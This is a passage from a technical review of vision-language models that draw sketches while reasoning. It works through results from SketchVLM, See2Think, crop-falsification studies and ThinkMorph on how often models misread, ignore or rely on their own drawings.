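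Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Image Generation*, instead checked the images by hand. In their system, a VLM writes a request and a separate image generator carries it out. They judged that 75% of 120 images followed the request. The final answer was right 87% of the time when the image followed the request and 43% when it did not.

So about 90 images were faithful, and about 12 of them led to wrong answers, as did about 17 of the 30 or so unfaithful images. Roughly 41% of the errors (12 of 29) therefore came after a faithful image. Singhi and colleagues attribute these errors to misreading or faulty reasoning, but don't give a figure for each. Correcting the unfaithful images might not raise accuracy to the 87% achieved with faithful ones, because problems that are hard to draw may also be hard to answer.

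### The same sketch from a different source

Neither Visual Sketchpad nor MIRA compares how a model reads its own sketch with how it reads an identical one from someone else. In Visual Sketchpad, GPT-4o and LLaVA received the same final pictures, but they are different models, and GPT-4o also had its own plotting code in its context. In MIRA, the tested models did not draw the sketches.

Zeller and colleagues come closer. They had three unified models generate pictures as they worked, then replaced those pictures with correct ones. In choosing the pieces that fill a shape, the two Gemini image models improved greatly and did better than the corresponding text-only models. On two folding tasks, the correct pictures only brought them level with the text-only models. On the remaining tasks, even correct pictures did not reliably raise accuracy above chance. Supplying the pictures one step at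 a time made little difference.

The researchers call the remaining failures "interpretation errors", a broader term than reading error because it includes cases where a model reads the picture correctly but can't use it to choose a move. The models' own pictures were often wrong, so any improvement with the supplied pictures could come entirely from fixing the drawing errors, not from the change of source.

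A cleaner test would give a model's own correct sketches back to it in a new conversation, with the question but without the earlier plan or code. The pixels would be identical, so a consistent difference in accuracy would have to come from the missing history. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, keeping the history made almost no difference to GPT-4o's results, though the drawings were simple.

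## SketchVLM: drawing on an image and looking at it again

SketchVLM, a 2026 system, lays a model's strokes over the user's image. The VLM can either write out all its strokes at once and never see them, or draw one stroke at a time and receive the marked image after each. Comparing the two modes comes close to testing whether a model benefits from looking at its own marks. Collins and colleagues found little sign that it does, and in one case accuracy was much lower in the stroke-by-stroke mode. Gemini 3 Pro correctly predicted where a ball would land 96.0% of the time when it drew everything at once, and 80.0% when it drew stroke by stroke.

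### Strokes as text

SketchVLM needs no extra training or separate vision tools. As Collins and colleagues describe it, the software can first add a coordinate grid, with numbers along the left and bottom edges of the image. The model then receives a long prompt with instructions for writing a stroke as a list of points, a value between 0 and 1 for how far along the stroke each point lies, and a short name. A mark can also be text, such as a number placed on an object.

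One published answer to a falling-ball problem has five strokes. The scale runs from 0 to 1,000, with the second number increasing downwards, and the last four strokes run

- from (350, 400) to (300, 540), as the ball drops
- from (300, 540) to (500, 670), as it rolls
- from (500, 670) to (640, 710), after a bounce
- from (640, 710) to (730, 950), as it drops again.

The model's final answer is bucket 3. If the three buckets are equally wide, the third begins at about x = 667, so the last pair of coordinates already gives the answer. Each stroke also starts exactly where the previous one ended, which is easy when the previous coordinates are in the text.

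In the one-pass mode, the model writes the strokes and the answer in a single response. The software renders the strokes only afterwards, so the model never receives the sketch and can't misread it, though it may still misread the original image.

The turn-by-turn mode makes that possible. The prompt limits the model to exactly one stroke per turn, with no explanations. On the next turn, the model receives the task again, with its earlier strokes both drawn on the image and given as text. Once the model has finished drawing, it returns an empty response and is then prompted in a last call for only the final answer. On the falling-ball test above, Gemini 3 Pro took 5.1 turns on average and GPT-5 took 6.2.

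### Balls, mazes, dots and counting

Collins and colleagues used seven tasks, five of which bear on misreading:

- VPCT, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, has 100 hand-made pictures of a ball above some ramps and three buckets. The model predicts which bucket the ball will land in. Three volunteers each scored 100%, according to Epoch AI's *VPCT*, a description of the test by an AI research institute.
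- Ball Drop is a similar test of 198 computer-made pictures, with one to three ramps and four containers. Because a physics simulator produced the correct path, the researchers know where the ball goes at every moment as well as where it lands.
- Mazes are grids of 3 by 3 cells. The model receives a list of moves, such as right, right, down, and has to draw the route and decide whether it reaches the goal without crossing a wall. The researchers made 200 mazes and changed one move in each correct route to create an invalid one. A guess is right half the time.
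- Connecting the dots uses 100 pictures, including worksheets from the Internet. The score is the distance in pixels between each dot and the nearest point the model drew. The researchers combine these distances into one error per picture and report the median picture.
- Counting uses 1,189 photographs and other images from three existing collections, with up to ten objects to count. The model puts a number on each object and then gives the total.

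### Accuracy in the two modes

The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the dots. GPT-5 had the coordinate grid in all three of its rows and Gemini 3 Pro had it in none, because each model drew better that way.

| Model and mode | VPCT | Ball Drop | Mazes | Dot error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no drawing | 67.0 | 67.2 | 98.0 | – |
| GPT-5, one pass | 70.0 | 68.5 | 92.8 | 40.1 |
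| GPT-5, turn by turn | 68.0 | 63.1 | 82.1 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no drawing | 89.3 | 83.8 | 99.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one pass | 96.0 | 79.7 | 98.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, turn by turn | 80.0 | 79.8 | 98.2 | 4.8 |

Collins and colleagues describe the two drawing modes as similar in accuracy, which is true of most of the table. But Gemini's 16-point fall on VPCT and GPT-5's fall of almost 11 points on mazes are both too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5's fall of about five points on Ball Drop could well be chance, since it is a difference of roughly 11 pictures.

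Gemini scored highest on VPCT when it drew in one pass and never saw its sketch. Drawing this way raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 96.0%, so the benefit must have come from working out the path and writing it down. Chen and colleagues found something similar with LLaVA-Next. Its geometry scores rose when it wrote drawing code, but hardly rose further when it received the picture.

Drawing lowered GPT-5's score on mazes from 98.0% with the grid and no drawing to 92.8% when it drew in one pass and 82.1% when it drew turn by turn. Misreading its own strokes can't explain the first drop, because in one pass the model never saw its strokes rendered. So something else about drawing made GPT-5 worse, and it may also have contributed to the second drop.

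### How misreading could cause the fall

A misread stroke could spoil a VPCT answer. Suppose the ball's path so far ends just past the right edge of a ramp, but the model misreads it as ending on the ramp. With its next stroke, the model draws the ball rolling back to the left, and the ball lands in the wrong bucket. The model can't undo a stroke in SketchVLM, so the mistake stays in every later image.

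Very few such slips would be needed. If each of five turns goes right with probability p, and a single slip ruins the answer, the fall from 96.0% to 80.0% requires

p⁵ = 80.0 / 96.0 ≈ 0.833, so p ≈ 0.964

An extra slip on fewer than 4% of turns would be enough.

But the same explanation should apply to Ball Drop, where Gemini also took five turns on average and had to continue a path from its last point. At the same slip rate, its accuracy would have fallen from 79.7% to about 66%, but it was 79.8%. Gemini's dot error barely changed either, though this is weaker evidence because the dots are numbered, so a model can find the next one without looking at the lines it has already drawn. The VPCT pictures may be harder to continue a path on, or Gemini may have misread its strokes rarely and lost the VPCT points for some other reason.

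The modes also differ in ways unrelated to reading a sketch. In one pass, the model can work out the ball's whole path before drawing any of it. In the turn-by-turn mode, it must draw the first stroke before it has written the rest. On the next turn it receives the strokes, apparently without the reasoning behind them, so it may plan one route on the first turn and a different one on the third. The instruction to leave out explanations also removes a place to reason, and the final call allows only the answer.

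In the turn-by-turn mode, the model decides when the drawing is complete, and if it stops early, it has to answer from an unfinished path. Strokes can also cover the picture beneath them. A line that crosses a maze wall hides a little of the wall the model needs to notice.

A fairer comparison would keep the turn-by-turn prompts and the text list of strokes the same, and vary only whether the model receives the marked image or the clean original. If accuracy were higher with the clean image, the rendered strokes would be reducing accuracy, though they might do so by covering something important instead of being misread. Collins and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the marked image and removing the text list.

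### Taking away the list of strokes

When Gemini 3 Pro received only the picture of its earlier strokes, without the coordinates, its drawings were noticeably worse. It often tried to redraw existing strokes, and its new strokes didn't connect to the existing path. The researchers therefore kept the text list of coordinates for all the turn-by-turn results they reported.

This is the best evidence in the SketchVLM work that a model misreads its own marks. In the five-stroke example, a model with the list can copy the point (500, 670) from the end of one stroke to the start of the next. Without the list, it has to find the end of the line in the picture and work out the coordinates. A person would see at once from the same picture which parts of the path were finished and where to start the next stroke.

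It also means that the models that scored 80.0% and 82.1% in the table had access to a text record of their drawing. If Gemini relied mainly on that record to continue its paths, misreading the picture would have affected those runs less than one might expect. The worse Gemini is at reading its strokes, the more it would benefit from using the record instead.

The evidence is thin, however, because Collins and colleagues show the problem through example drawings from one model and don't report how often it happened or how far accuracy fell. Some of the trouble may also have been confusion about the task. The prompt asks for a path, so a model that finds one already on the image, with no record of having drawn it, could reasonably start from the beginning. Joining the lines also requires precision, and a model could correctly identify where a line ends but still write a coordinate that is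 20 pixels off.

In the Whiteboard-of-Thought experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o's results changed by less than 1% depending on whether it kept its earlier code. GPT-4o had finished drawing and only needed to name what the drawing showed. Gemini had to continue the drawing, which requires the exact positions that the text list supplies.

### Why the grid helped GPT-5 and hurt Gemini

How well a model can express a location in an image as numbers depends partly on the coordinate system. Without the grid, the model in SketchVLM gives coordinates from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. With the grid, it refers to numbered cells and can read the numbers along the edges. The table shows the results for drawing in one pass.

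| Model | VPCT | Ball Drop | Mazes | Dot error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no grid | 59.0 | 63.1 | 88.7 | 110.5 |
| GPT-5, grid | 70.0 | 68.5 | 92.8 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no grid | 96.0 | 79.7 | 98.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, grid | 91.0 | 82.3 | 99.5 | 33.2 |

GPT-5 improved on everything with the numbered grid. It evidently could not place points well without a visible scale, and the printed numbers gave it a reference. They also seem to have helped it read the picture, because the grid raised its maze accuracy from 92.3% to 98.0% even when it wasn't drawing.

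Gemini placed dots very accurately without help, and its error with the grid was seven times as large. Collins and colleagues suggest that the cells limit precision. If a model always picks the right cell but can only name the cell, its error depends on the cell's width w. The horizontal and vertical errors are each spread evenly between −w/2 and w/2, and the typical distance from the true point is

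√(w²/12 + w²/12) = w/√6 ≈ 0.41w

With cells 50 pixels wide, that is about 20 pixels. This arrangement helps a model that would otherwise be off by 110 pixels but hurts one that would be off by only 5.

Results from an earlier version of the paper support this for simple pictures. On scattered dots with the grid, the typical errors of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 (an open model) were all between 19 and 21 pixels, which looks very much like a common limit. Gemini 3 Pro's typical error rose from 4 pixels without the grid to 24 with it.

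Rounding can't explain all of the error, though. On dots that traced the outline of an object, Gemini 3 Pro's typical error with the grid was about 174 pixels, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40. A second hypothesis from Collins and colleagues fits this result better. They suggest that Gemini 3 Pro usually works on a scale of 0 to 1,000 and does not always adapt to another. When they gave it a scale of 0 to 2,000, it mostly adapted, but some drawings had the right shape in the wrong place or were squashed. A few such failures would be enough to make the average error very large.

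With the grid, Gemini's accuracy rose slightly on Ball Drop and mazes, where a path can be 30 pixels off and still end in the right place. The grid made Gemini's sketches less exact without making its answers generally worse, so an imprecise line is poor evidence that the answer beside it is wrong.

### Numbers on the wrong objects

In the counting task, a model's marks can be checked against its answer. A number is considered correctly placed if it lies inside a box around one of the target objects, with at most one number per object. Collins and colleagues got the boxes from SAM 3, a separate model that outlines objects.

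| Model | Correct totals (%) | Correctly placed numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.4 | 51.0 |

Gemini's two figures are close. GPT-5 gave the right total for three quarters of the images but put about half of its numbers in the wrong place.

The left column is a share of images and the right one a share of markers, so the gap between them is not a rate of contradictions. If a photograph shows eight sheep and GPT-5 writes the numbers 1 to 8 with four of them on the grass, half the markers are wrong but the total is correct, because it depends only on the highest number.

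GPT-5 gave the right total for 72.0% of the images when it drew nothing, and drawing markers added only 3.4 points. It may have estimated the total from the image and then written that many numbers at approximate positions for the objects.

Inaccurate placement is probably a large part of the explanation. In another of the seven tasks, the model had to write the name of each part of an object on the part itself, and GPT-5 placed only 20.4% of the labels correctly. Allowing a margin of 15 pixels around each part raised GPT-5's score to 35.9% and Gemini's from 60.3% to 78.3%. Many of Gemini's misses were therefore within 15 pixels of the correct part, but most of GPT-5's were farther away.

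These are all drawing errors, which a person can spot by looking at the sheep. GPT-5 didn't misread the sketch, because in one pass it never saw where its numbers had landed. These results don't show what GPT-5 would do if it received the picture back with a 4 on an empty patch of grass. It might move on as if it had marked the fourth sheep, or it might notice an unmarked sheep and count it again.

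### Does the drawing match the answer?

Collins and colleagues measured what they call annotation-text alignment for the mazes and the two ball tasks. They gave another VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, each marked image without the first model's written answer and asked it to infer the answer from the marks. The score is how often Gemini's inference matched the written answer.

| Who drew and who answered | VPCT | Ball Drop | Mazes | Mean |
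|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 98.5 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro drew, Gemini 3 Pro answered | 93.0 | 41.4 | 80.3 | 71.6 |

(ThinkMorph, one of the baselines, averaged 46.8%.)

GPT-5 answered only 70.0% of the VPCT problems correctly, but the judge matched its answer on 99.0%. The judge must therefore have chosen the same wrong bucket as GPT-5 on about 29 of the 100 pictures, and the drawn path is the obvious reason. So the two can't have agreed mainly because the judge ignored the marks and solved the problems correctly itself. The same check isn't possible for the mazes, where both models were nearly always right.

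The last row of the table is different in kind, because there the model that answered really did look at a finished sketch. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image editor, drew a path on the picture, and Gemini 3 Pro then answered from the edited image. On Ball Drop, Gemini was right 62.6% of the time, but its answer matched the judge's reading of the sketch only 41.4% of the time. So on at least 21% of the pictures, Gemini gave the right answer while the judge inferred a different one. The likeliest reason is that Gemini disregarded a bad path and worked out the physics for itself. Nano Banana Pro often drew balls passing through solid platforms, and sometimes it removed the platforms. (Gemini would have done better without the sketch. It scored 83.8% on the original pictures.)

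Both SketchVLM models had the most mismatches on the mazes, and the researchers sorted 101 of these failures by hand. For Gemini, 72.4% involved a confusing sketch, which is consistent with 42 of 58 cases. For GPT-5, 51.2% were contradictions, in which the drawing pointed to one answer and the text gave the other. That is consistent with 22 of 43 cases. If the 58 and 43 cases are all the mismatches the judge found, Gemini drew a confusing sketch on about 11% of the mazes and GPT-5 contradicted its sketch on about 6%.

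Confusing sketches are drawing errors, and mazes easily lead to them. To show that a route is invalid, a model may stop its line at the wall or continue it through. Both are acceptable under the researchers' grading rubric. But a line through a wall can mean either that the move is illegal or that the model drew carelessly, and a viewer can't always tell which.

GPT-5's contradictions are harder to explain. It wrote the strokes and then immediately gave an answer that disagreed with them, even though the coordinates were still in its context. It had not received an image of the rendered path, so this isn't a misreading of the sketch in the usual sense. GPT-5 may have reached its answer before drawing, and then drawn a route that didn't match it.

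The judge is itself a VLM that can misread a drawing, so some mismatches may be its own mistakes. Sorting the failures by hand helps catch these, but it can't recover cases where the judge misread a sketch and its reading happened to match the answer. Three people and the judge rated the quality of 2,250 drawings from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among the people was 0.84. The judge's agreement with them was moderate, at 0.51, and fell to between 0.40 and 0.44 on invalid mazes, where it tended to miss lines that cut through walls. The ratings measured the quality of a drawing rather than which answer it implies, but seeing whether a line crosses a wall matters for both.

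Even a perfect judge could only establish that the drawing and the answer agree. A model that chose bucket 3 in its private reasoning and then drew a path to it would score as well as one that followed the path to find the answer. Telling the two apart requires changing the drawing and checking whether the answer changes.

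## See2Think: withholding or falsifying the drawn image

*See2Think* (July 2026) tested four models on the same 1,200 problems under four conditions. The model reasoned in text, planned a drawing but did not receive it, received the drawing it asked for, or received a falsified one. Only one model was more accurate when it received the drawing than when it only planned it, but all four were less accurate when the drawing was falsified.

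### Problems that a caption does not solve

The problems come from nine existing datasets and fall into 12 categories of 100 each. Six categories use flat diagrams: geometry, spatial puzzles, physics, chemistry, science questions and abstract patterns. Two use computer-generated 3D scenes, with questions about the objects' attributes, number and positions. The researchers group the other four as real-world reasoning: robot manipulation, robot state changes, visual commonsense and intuitive physics.

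To remove problems that words alone could solve, the researchers had one model write a detailed caption for each image. A second model then tried the question five times with only the caption. They dropped the problem if the second model was right at least three times.

This filter shows that a problem depends on its original image, but not that it requires a sketch. A model that reads images accurately might get all the visual information it needs from the original.

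### The four conditions

- Text reasoning: the model receives the original image and writes a complete solution.
- Planned drawing: the model works one step at a time and may propose an action, such as drawing a line or circling an object, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. Nothing happens to the image, and the prompt warns the model not to treat its proposals as evidence.
- Rendered drawing: a separate renderer carries out the action and returns the changed picture. The model must request exactly one action in its first step, and the prompt recommends one to three overall.
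- Corrupted drawing: the prompt and procedure are the same as for the rendered drawing, but the returned picture contains false information. The model receives no warning.

Only the rendered and corrupted conditions share a prompt, which requires the model to make a first drawing. That drawing is optional when the model only plans, so some of the difference between planning and rendering could come from the instructions. The original image and the text of the requested action stay in the context, so a model that gets a bad picture back can still use either of them.

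### The renderer and the false pictures

The researchers never name the software that makes the drawings. They describe it as a constrained workspace that receives the current picture and the requested action but not the question, so it can't add the solution to the picture.

The false pictures come from an image editor instructed to change key areas of the image misleadingly while keeping the result natural-looking. Unlike the ordinary renderer, this editor receives the problem. The published instructions have no field for the requested action, although the researchers intended the false picture to show the same general type of operation. In one example, false markers in a 3D scene changed o3's count from 2 to 5.

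The researchers checked 120 false pictures against five criteria, including whether the change was actually wrong, whether it mattered to the question and whether the rest of the image stayed intact. Only 68 (56.7%) failed none. On those 68, the number of correct answers fell from 29 with the intended drawing to 23 with the false one. On the 26 that failed exactly one criterion, it rose from 10 to 13. The differences are only a few problems, but they suggest that the overall results understate the effect of a well-made false picture.

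### Useful drawings and relied-on drawings

The table gives accuracy in per cent on all 1,200 problems.

| Model | Text reasoning | Planned drawing | Rendered drawing | Corrupted drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Many of these gaps are small. Two independent sets of 1,200 answers, each with a true accuracy of 45%, would differ by more than four points about one time in twenty. Chance differences should be somewhat smaller here because every condition uses the same problems, but a gap of one or two points for a single model is still weak evidence of a real effect.

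A sketch is useful if receiving it makes the model more accurate, and the model relies on it if changing the sketch changes the model's answers. GPT-5.5 showed some signs of relying on drawings that were not useful on balance. It scored 3.4 points lower with the rendered drawing than with the plan alone, and a further 2.3 points lower when the drawing was false.

Small changes in accuracy can also hide many changed answers, so a net effect near zero doesn't mean the models ignored the sketches. Across the four models' 4,800 pairs of planned and rendered runs, about 450 answers went from wrong to right when the model received the drawing, and about 500 went from right to wrong.

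Corrupting the drawing changed the meaning of the answer in 32.7% of Gemini's runs, 50.6% of o3's, 52.0% of GPT-5.5's and 54.2% of Qwen's. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, but the researchers don't report how often a model gives a different answer when they rerun the rendered condition. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) includes such a baseline for ThinkMorph on chart questions, where repeated text-only runs agreed 86% of the time, which shows that an answer can change without any intervention. That baseline can't be subtracted from the See2Think figures because it comes from a different model on easier material.

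### GPT-5.5 on geometry

The strangest result is in geometry. There are 100 problems, so each percentage is also a number of problems.

| Model | Text reasoning | Planned drawing | Rendered drawing | Corrupted drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 60 | 46 | 55 |
| o3 | 35 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 77 | 77 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30 | 31 | 30 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 solved 35 fewer problems with rendered drawings than with text reasoning, a gap far too large to be chance. But it already solved 21 fewer in the planned condition, where there was no new picture to misread. The step-by-step format more likely caused that part of the drop, since GPT-5.5 could write the whole solution at once in text reasoning. It solved another 14 fewer when the drawings were added, while Gemini and o3 showed no further drop.

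GPT-5.5 then solved nine more problems with the corrupted drawings than with the ones it had asked for. This could easily be chance. The difference depends only on the problems that it solved in one condition and failed in the other. The researchers don't say how many of these there were, but if there were 31, 20 would favour the corrupted drawing and 11 the intended one, and 31 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. This is also the largest reversal among 48 combinations of model and category, 19 of which favour the corrupted drawing, and the most extreme of 48 results will usually look odd.

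If the difference is real, the intended drawings may have been bad. An extra line that slightly misses its corner can mislead as much as a deliberate falsification. About 43% of the audited false pictures failed at least one quality criterion. An obvious change might do less harm than a small mistake, because GPT-5.5 could detect the mismatch with the original picture and go back to it.

GPT-5.5 may also have asked for lines that didn't help. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) describes how Bagel-Canvas, a model that generates its own diagrams, drew an ineffective line for a circle problem and then miscalculated. On the same problem, a model that only described two better lines in words found the correct radius. If some of See2Think's false pictures left out the line GPT-5.5 had requested, they could have prevented this kind of mistake. The published scores aren't enough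 to tell which explanation is right.

### The cost of a false picture in 3D scenes

Averaging over the four models gives a much clearer pattern.

| Problems | Text reasoning | Planned drawing | Rendered drawing | Corrupted drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat diagrams (600) | 47.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| 3D scenes (200) | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Real-world (400) | 39.1 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.4 |

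Corrupting the drawings lowered accuracy by 13.6 points in 3D scenes and by less than half a point in each of the other two groups. Together, the four models gave 119 fewer correct answers with corrupted drawings than with rendered ones, and 109 of those were in the 3D scenes, which make up only a sixth of the problems. GPT-5.5's accuracy in 3D scenes fell the least, by 5.0 points, while the other models' fell by 13.0 to 19.5 points.

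One likely reason is that a small edit can change the answer to a 3D question. If the question is how many objects are behind a bus, adding one object or marking the wrong bus is enough. A flat diagram, by contrast, often has printed labels and lengths that the model can check against the original.

The fall in 3D scenes is good evidence that the models relied on the returned pictures, but not that they misread them. If a false picture shows five marked objects and the model reports five, it has read the picture correctly but answered the original question wrongly. A model that could not interpret the pictures would be harder to mislead in this way.

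Correct drawings helped the same models little. In 3D scenes, they averaged 64.9% when they planned a drawing without receiving it and 63.6% when they received it. They used the drawing when the original image would have worked just as well.

### Scores for each stage

The researchers also tried to find out where the process goes wrong. GPT-5.4 acted as judge for all 4,800 visual reasoning traces from the rendered condition. It picked the most important drawing step in each and gave three scores of 0, 0.5 or 1:

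- choice of action: whether the requested drawing targets something relevant to the question
- faithfulness: whether the returned picture carries out the request
- uptake: whether the later reasoning uses the picture.

| Model | Choice of action | Faithfulness | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| o3 | 0.978 | 0.614 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.976 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
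| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.958 | 0.594 | 0.871 |

Every model scores lowest on faithfulness, and the researchers call rendering the clearest bottleneck. The judge scored only 285 drawings as unfaithful, 3,140 as partly faithful and 1,375, or 29%, as fully faithful. In one published failure, Gemini generated an instruction to mark one object in a 3D scene, but the mark appeared on another.

A stage can score low without causing many wrong answers. The researchers publish separate scores for right and wrong answers in each group of problems. Weighting these scores by the number of answers gives the following averages.

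| Stage | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | 0.985 | 0.966 |
| Faithfulness | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Uptake | 0.804 | 0.782 |

Overall, the drawings that accompanied right answers were hardly more faithful than those that accompanied wrong ones, but the difference varied across the three groups of problems. Drawings with right answers were more faithful by 0.097 on average in 3D scenes, but less faithful by 0.065 in real-world problems.

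The 3D scenes also show that bad drawings lowered accuracy and that better rendering mostly prevented this. When the drawing was completely unfaithful, 15.7% of the answers went from right in the planned condition to wrong in the rendered one, while 6.4% went from wrong to right. When the drawing was fully faithful, the figures were 8.2% and 8.5%.

So rendering is the weakest stage, and its errors probably cause some wrong answers in 3D scenes. The evidence that it limits accuracy everywhere is weaker.

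### How many failures could be reading errors?

A reading error, in this sense, requires a correct, clear sketch. If most of the drawings were flawed, reading errors can't explain most of the failures.

The published scores allow a rough upper limit. Among the wrong answers, let f be the share with a fully faithful drawing and u the share with a completely unfaithful one. The rest score 0.5, so

f + 0.5 × (1 − f − u) = 0.611, which gives f = u + 0.222

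The whole study had 2,638 wrong answers and only 285 unfaithful drawings, so u is at most about 0.108, which puts f between 22% and 33%. So at most a third of the wrong answers followed a drawing that the judge considered fully faithful.

Not all of those would be reading errors either. The models were wrong on 52.7% of the problems when they reasoned in text and 55.0% when they received drawings. Most of the failures would probably have happened without a sketch, because the model misread the original image or reasoned badly about it.

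This is very different from the digit experiment, in which Menon and colleagues attributed 75% of the errors to misreading. In that experiment, an interpreter drew exactly what GPT-4o's code specified, and the task required almost nothing except reading the result. In See2Think, the renderer often carried out only part of the model's instructions, and the problems were much harder.

The limit of a third depends on what the judge counted as faithful. A score of 0.5 covers drawings with minor errors, and a person might still easily read the important part of such a drawing. If the model got that part wrong, the mistake could fairly be called a reading error, which would raise the limit. But the score compares the picture with the request, not with the problem. If a model requests a line between the wrong two points and gets it, the picture is faithful, but the sketch contains a drawing error.

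### Would the uptake score detect a misreading?

Suppose a model uses the renderer to highlight the crossings of a red and a blue line. The renderer returns a clear picture with two crossings highlighted. The model writes that the picture shows one crossing and answers 1.

Under the judge's prompt, a model gets the full uptake score of 1 when its later reasoning clearly uses the picture as evidence. The model did that, so it could score 1 despite misreading the picture. A lower score wouldn't identify the misreading either, because a model that ignores its drawing also gets a low score. Qwen had the highest uptake of the four models and the lowest accuracy, which could mean that it often misread its drawings, or that it read them correctly but the drawings or the reasoning were bad.

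Elsewhere, the researchers define uptake more strictly, as using information that is actually in the picture. The people who checked the judge's work had this stricter definition, but the prompt that produced the scores leaves it out.

The judge also classified the main source of each failure as the action, the rendering, the uptake, none of these, or unclear. Misreading was not a category, and the researchers don't publish how often the judge chose each one. The study therefore has no figure to compare with Menon and colleagues' 75%.

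Uptake seems to measure reliance on the drawing in 3D scenes. Corrupting the drawing lowered accuracy there by 3.5 points when the original run had an uptake score of 0, by 10.3 points at 0.5 and by 15.5 points at 1. For flat diagrams, the effect also rose with uptake but stayed small. Corruption raised accuracy by 4.4 points at an uptake score of 0, then lowered it by 0.7 points at 0.5 and 1.1 points at 1. For real-world problems, the effect did not rise steadily with uptake.

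Two people reviewed the judge's scores for 240 traces, a sample the researchers weighted towards failures and weak drawings. The table pools both reviewers' ratings.

| Judgement under review | Reasonable (%) | At least partly reasonable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of key step | 88.3 | 94.4 |
| Choice of action | 74.8 | 96.9 |
| Faithfulness | 70.2 | 92.9 |
| Uptake | 79.6 | 95.0 |

The reviewers disagreed considerably about what counts as fully reasonable. One accepted 83.8% of the faithfulness scores without reservation, and the other accepted 56.7%. They also saw the judge's scores and explanations, which makes it easier to agree with the judge than scoring from scratch would.

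Still, under the stricter rule, reviewers should have objected whenever the judge gave full marks to a model that had plainly misread its picture, and they rejected only 5.0% of the uptake scores outright. Such cases were therefore uncommon in this sample, unless the reviewers overlooked many of them or marked them as partly reasonable.

### False crops

Other researchers have falsified the pictures that come back from a zoom tool. A crop isn't quite a sketch, but the test works in the same way. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced each crop with one from a different part of the image. They used V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large photographs. DeepEyes lost 1.05 points and Pixel-Reasoner 1.64, and neither loss was statistically significant. When the researchers left the crops alone and put mistakes into the models' written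 reasoning, the losses were 13.09 and 8.20 points. These two models evidently depended far more on their own text than on the pictures they had requested. (*VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the opposite for models that generate images as they reason.)

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* covers six open models and shows how much they differ. The table gives each model's accuracy on V* with real crops and with random crops from elsewhere in the same image, and how often the model ran out of tool calls with the random crops.

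| Model | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Ran out of calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

The three models whose accuracy fell sharply often detected that the crop did not match their request. They requested another, received another wrong one, and continued until they ran out of calls. Many of their failures came from reading the false pictures correctly. When the researchers made the models answer upon reaching the call limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below its level with real crops.

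To isolate the effect of a single picture, the researchers also stopped some models immediately after a crop. They measured how far the probability of the right option exceeded that of the strongest wrong one, then repeated this with a false crop after exactly the same text:

effect of the picture = (lead after the real crop) − (lead after the false crop)

For DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a false one. The crop's content therefore contributed only 0.053, and most of the increase came with the request, whatever picture followed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead grew by 0.200 after a real crop and 0.001 after a false one, so nearly all of the increase came from the crop's content.

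None of these measurements directly tests whether the model can describe what is in the picture. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) comes closer by testing whether three models distinguish crops that contain the target from crops that miss it. Its standard for a faithful model includes describing the returned crop correctly.

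## ThinkMorph and other models that generate images themselves

In See2Think, a separate renderer often only partly carried out the model's drawing instructions. A unified model generates the picture itself, which removes this source of error. But it leaves no record of drawing instructions, so nobody can look up where a line was supposed to go.

### From noise to a picture and back to text

ThinkMorph is BAGEL with further training on worked solutions that mix text and pictures. As *Sketch, Don't Paint* describes it, the model first writes some text about the problem, then generates a picture by denoising. It starts from random noise, in the compressed form that BAGEL uses for images, and repeats one update 49 times:

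new picture = old picture + step size × predicted change

A neural network predicts each update to the picture from the current noisy picture, the question and the text so far. Every update alters the whole picture at once, so the model does not draw any particular line at a single moment. The layout forms before the fine detail. For a maze, the picture after one or two updates is a noisy copy of the map with no legible path. When the researchers had the model generate the whole picture in eight larger steps, the path was usually clear.

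The model then encodes the finished picture again to read it. Many unified models, including BAGEL, use a different encoder for reading than for generating, because the two tasks need different information. Features used to rebuild an image have to preserve exact shades and edges, while those used to answer questions about it mainly have to represent objects and their relations and can discard much of the rest. *Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found most unified models trade off the two abilities because of conflicting ways of encoding images.

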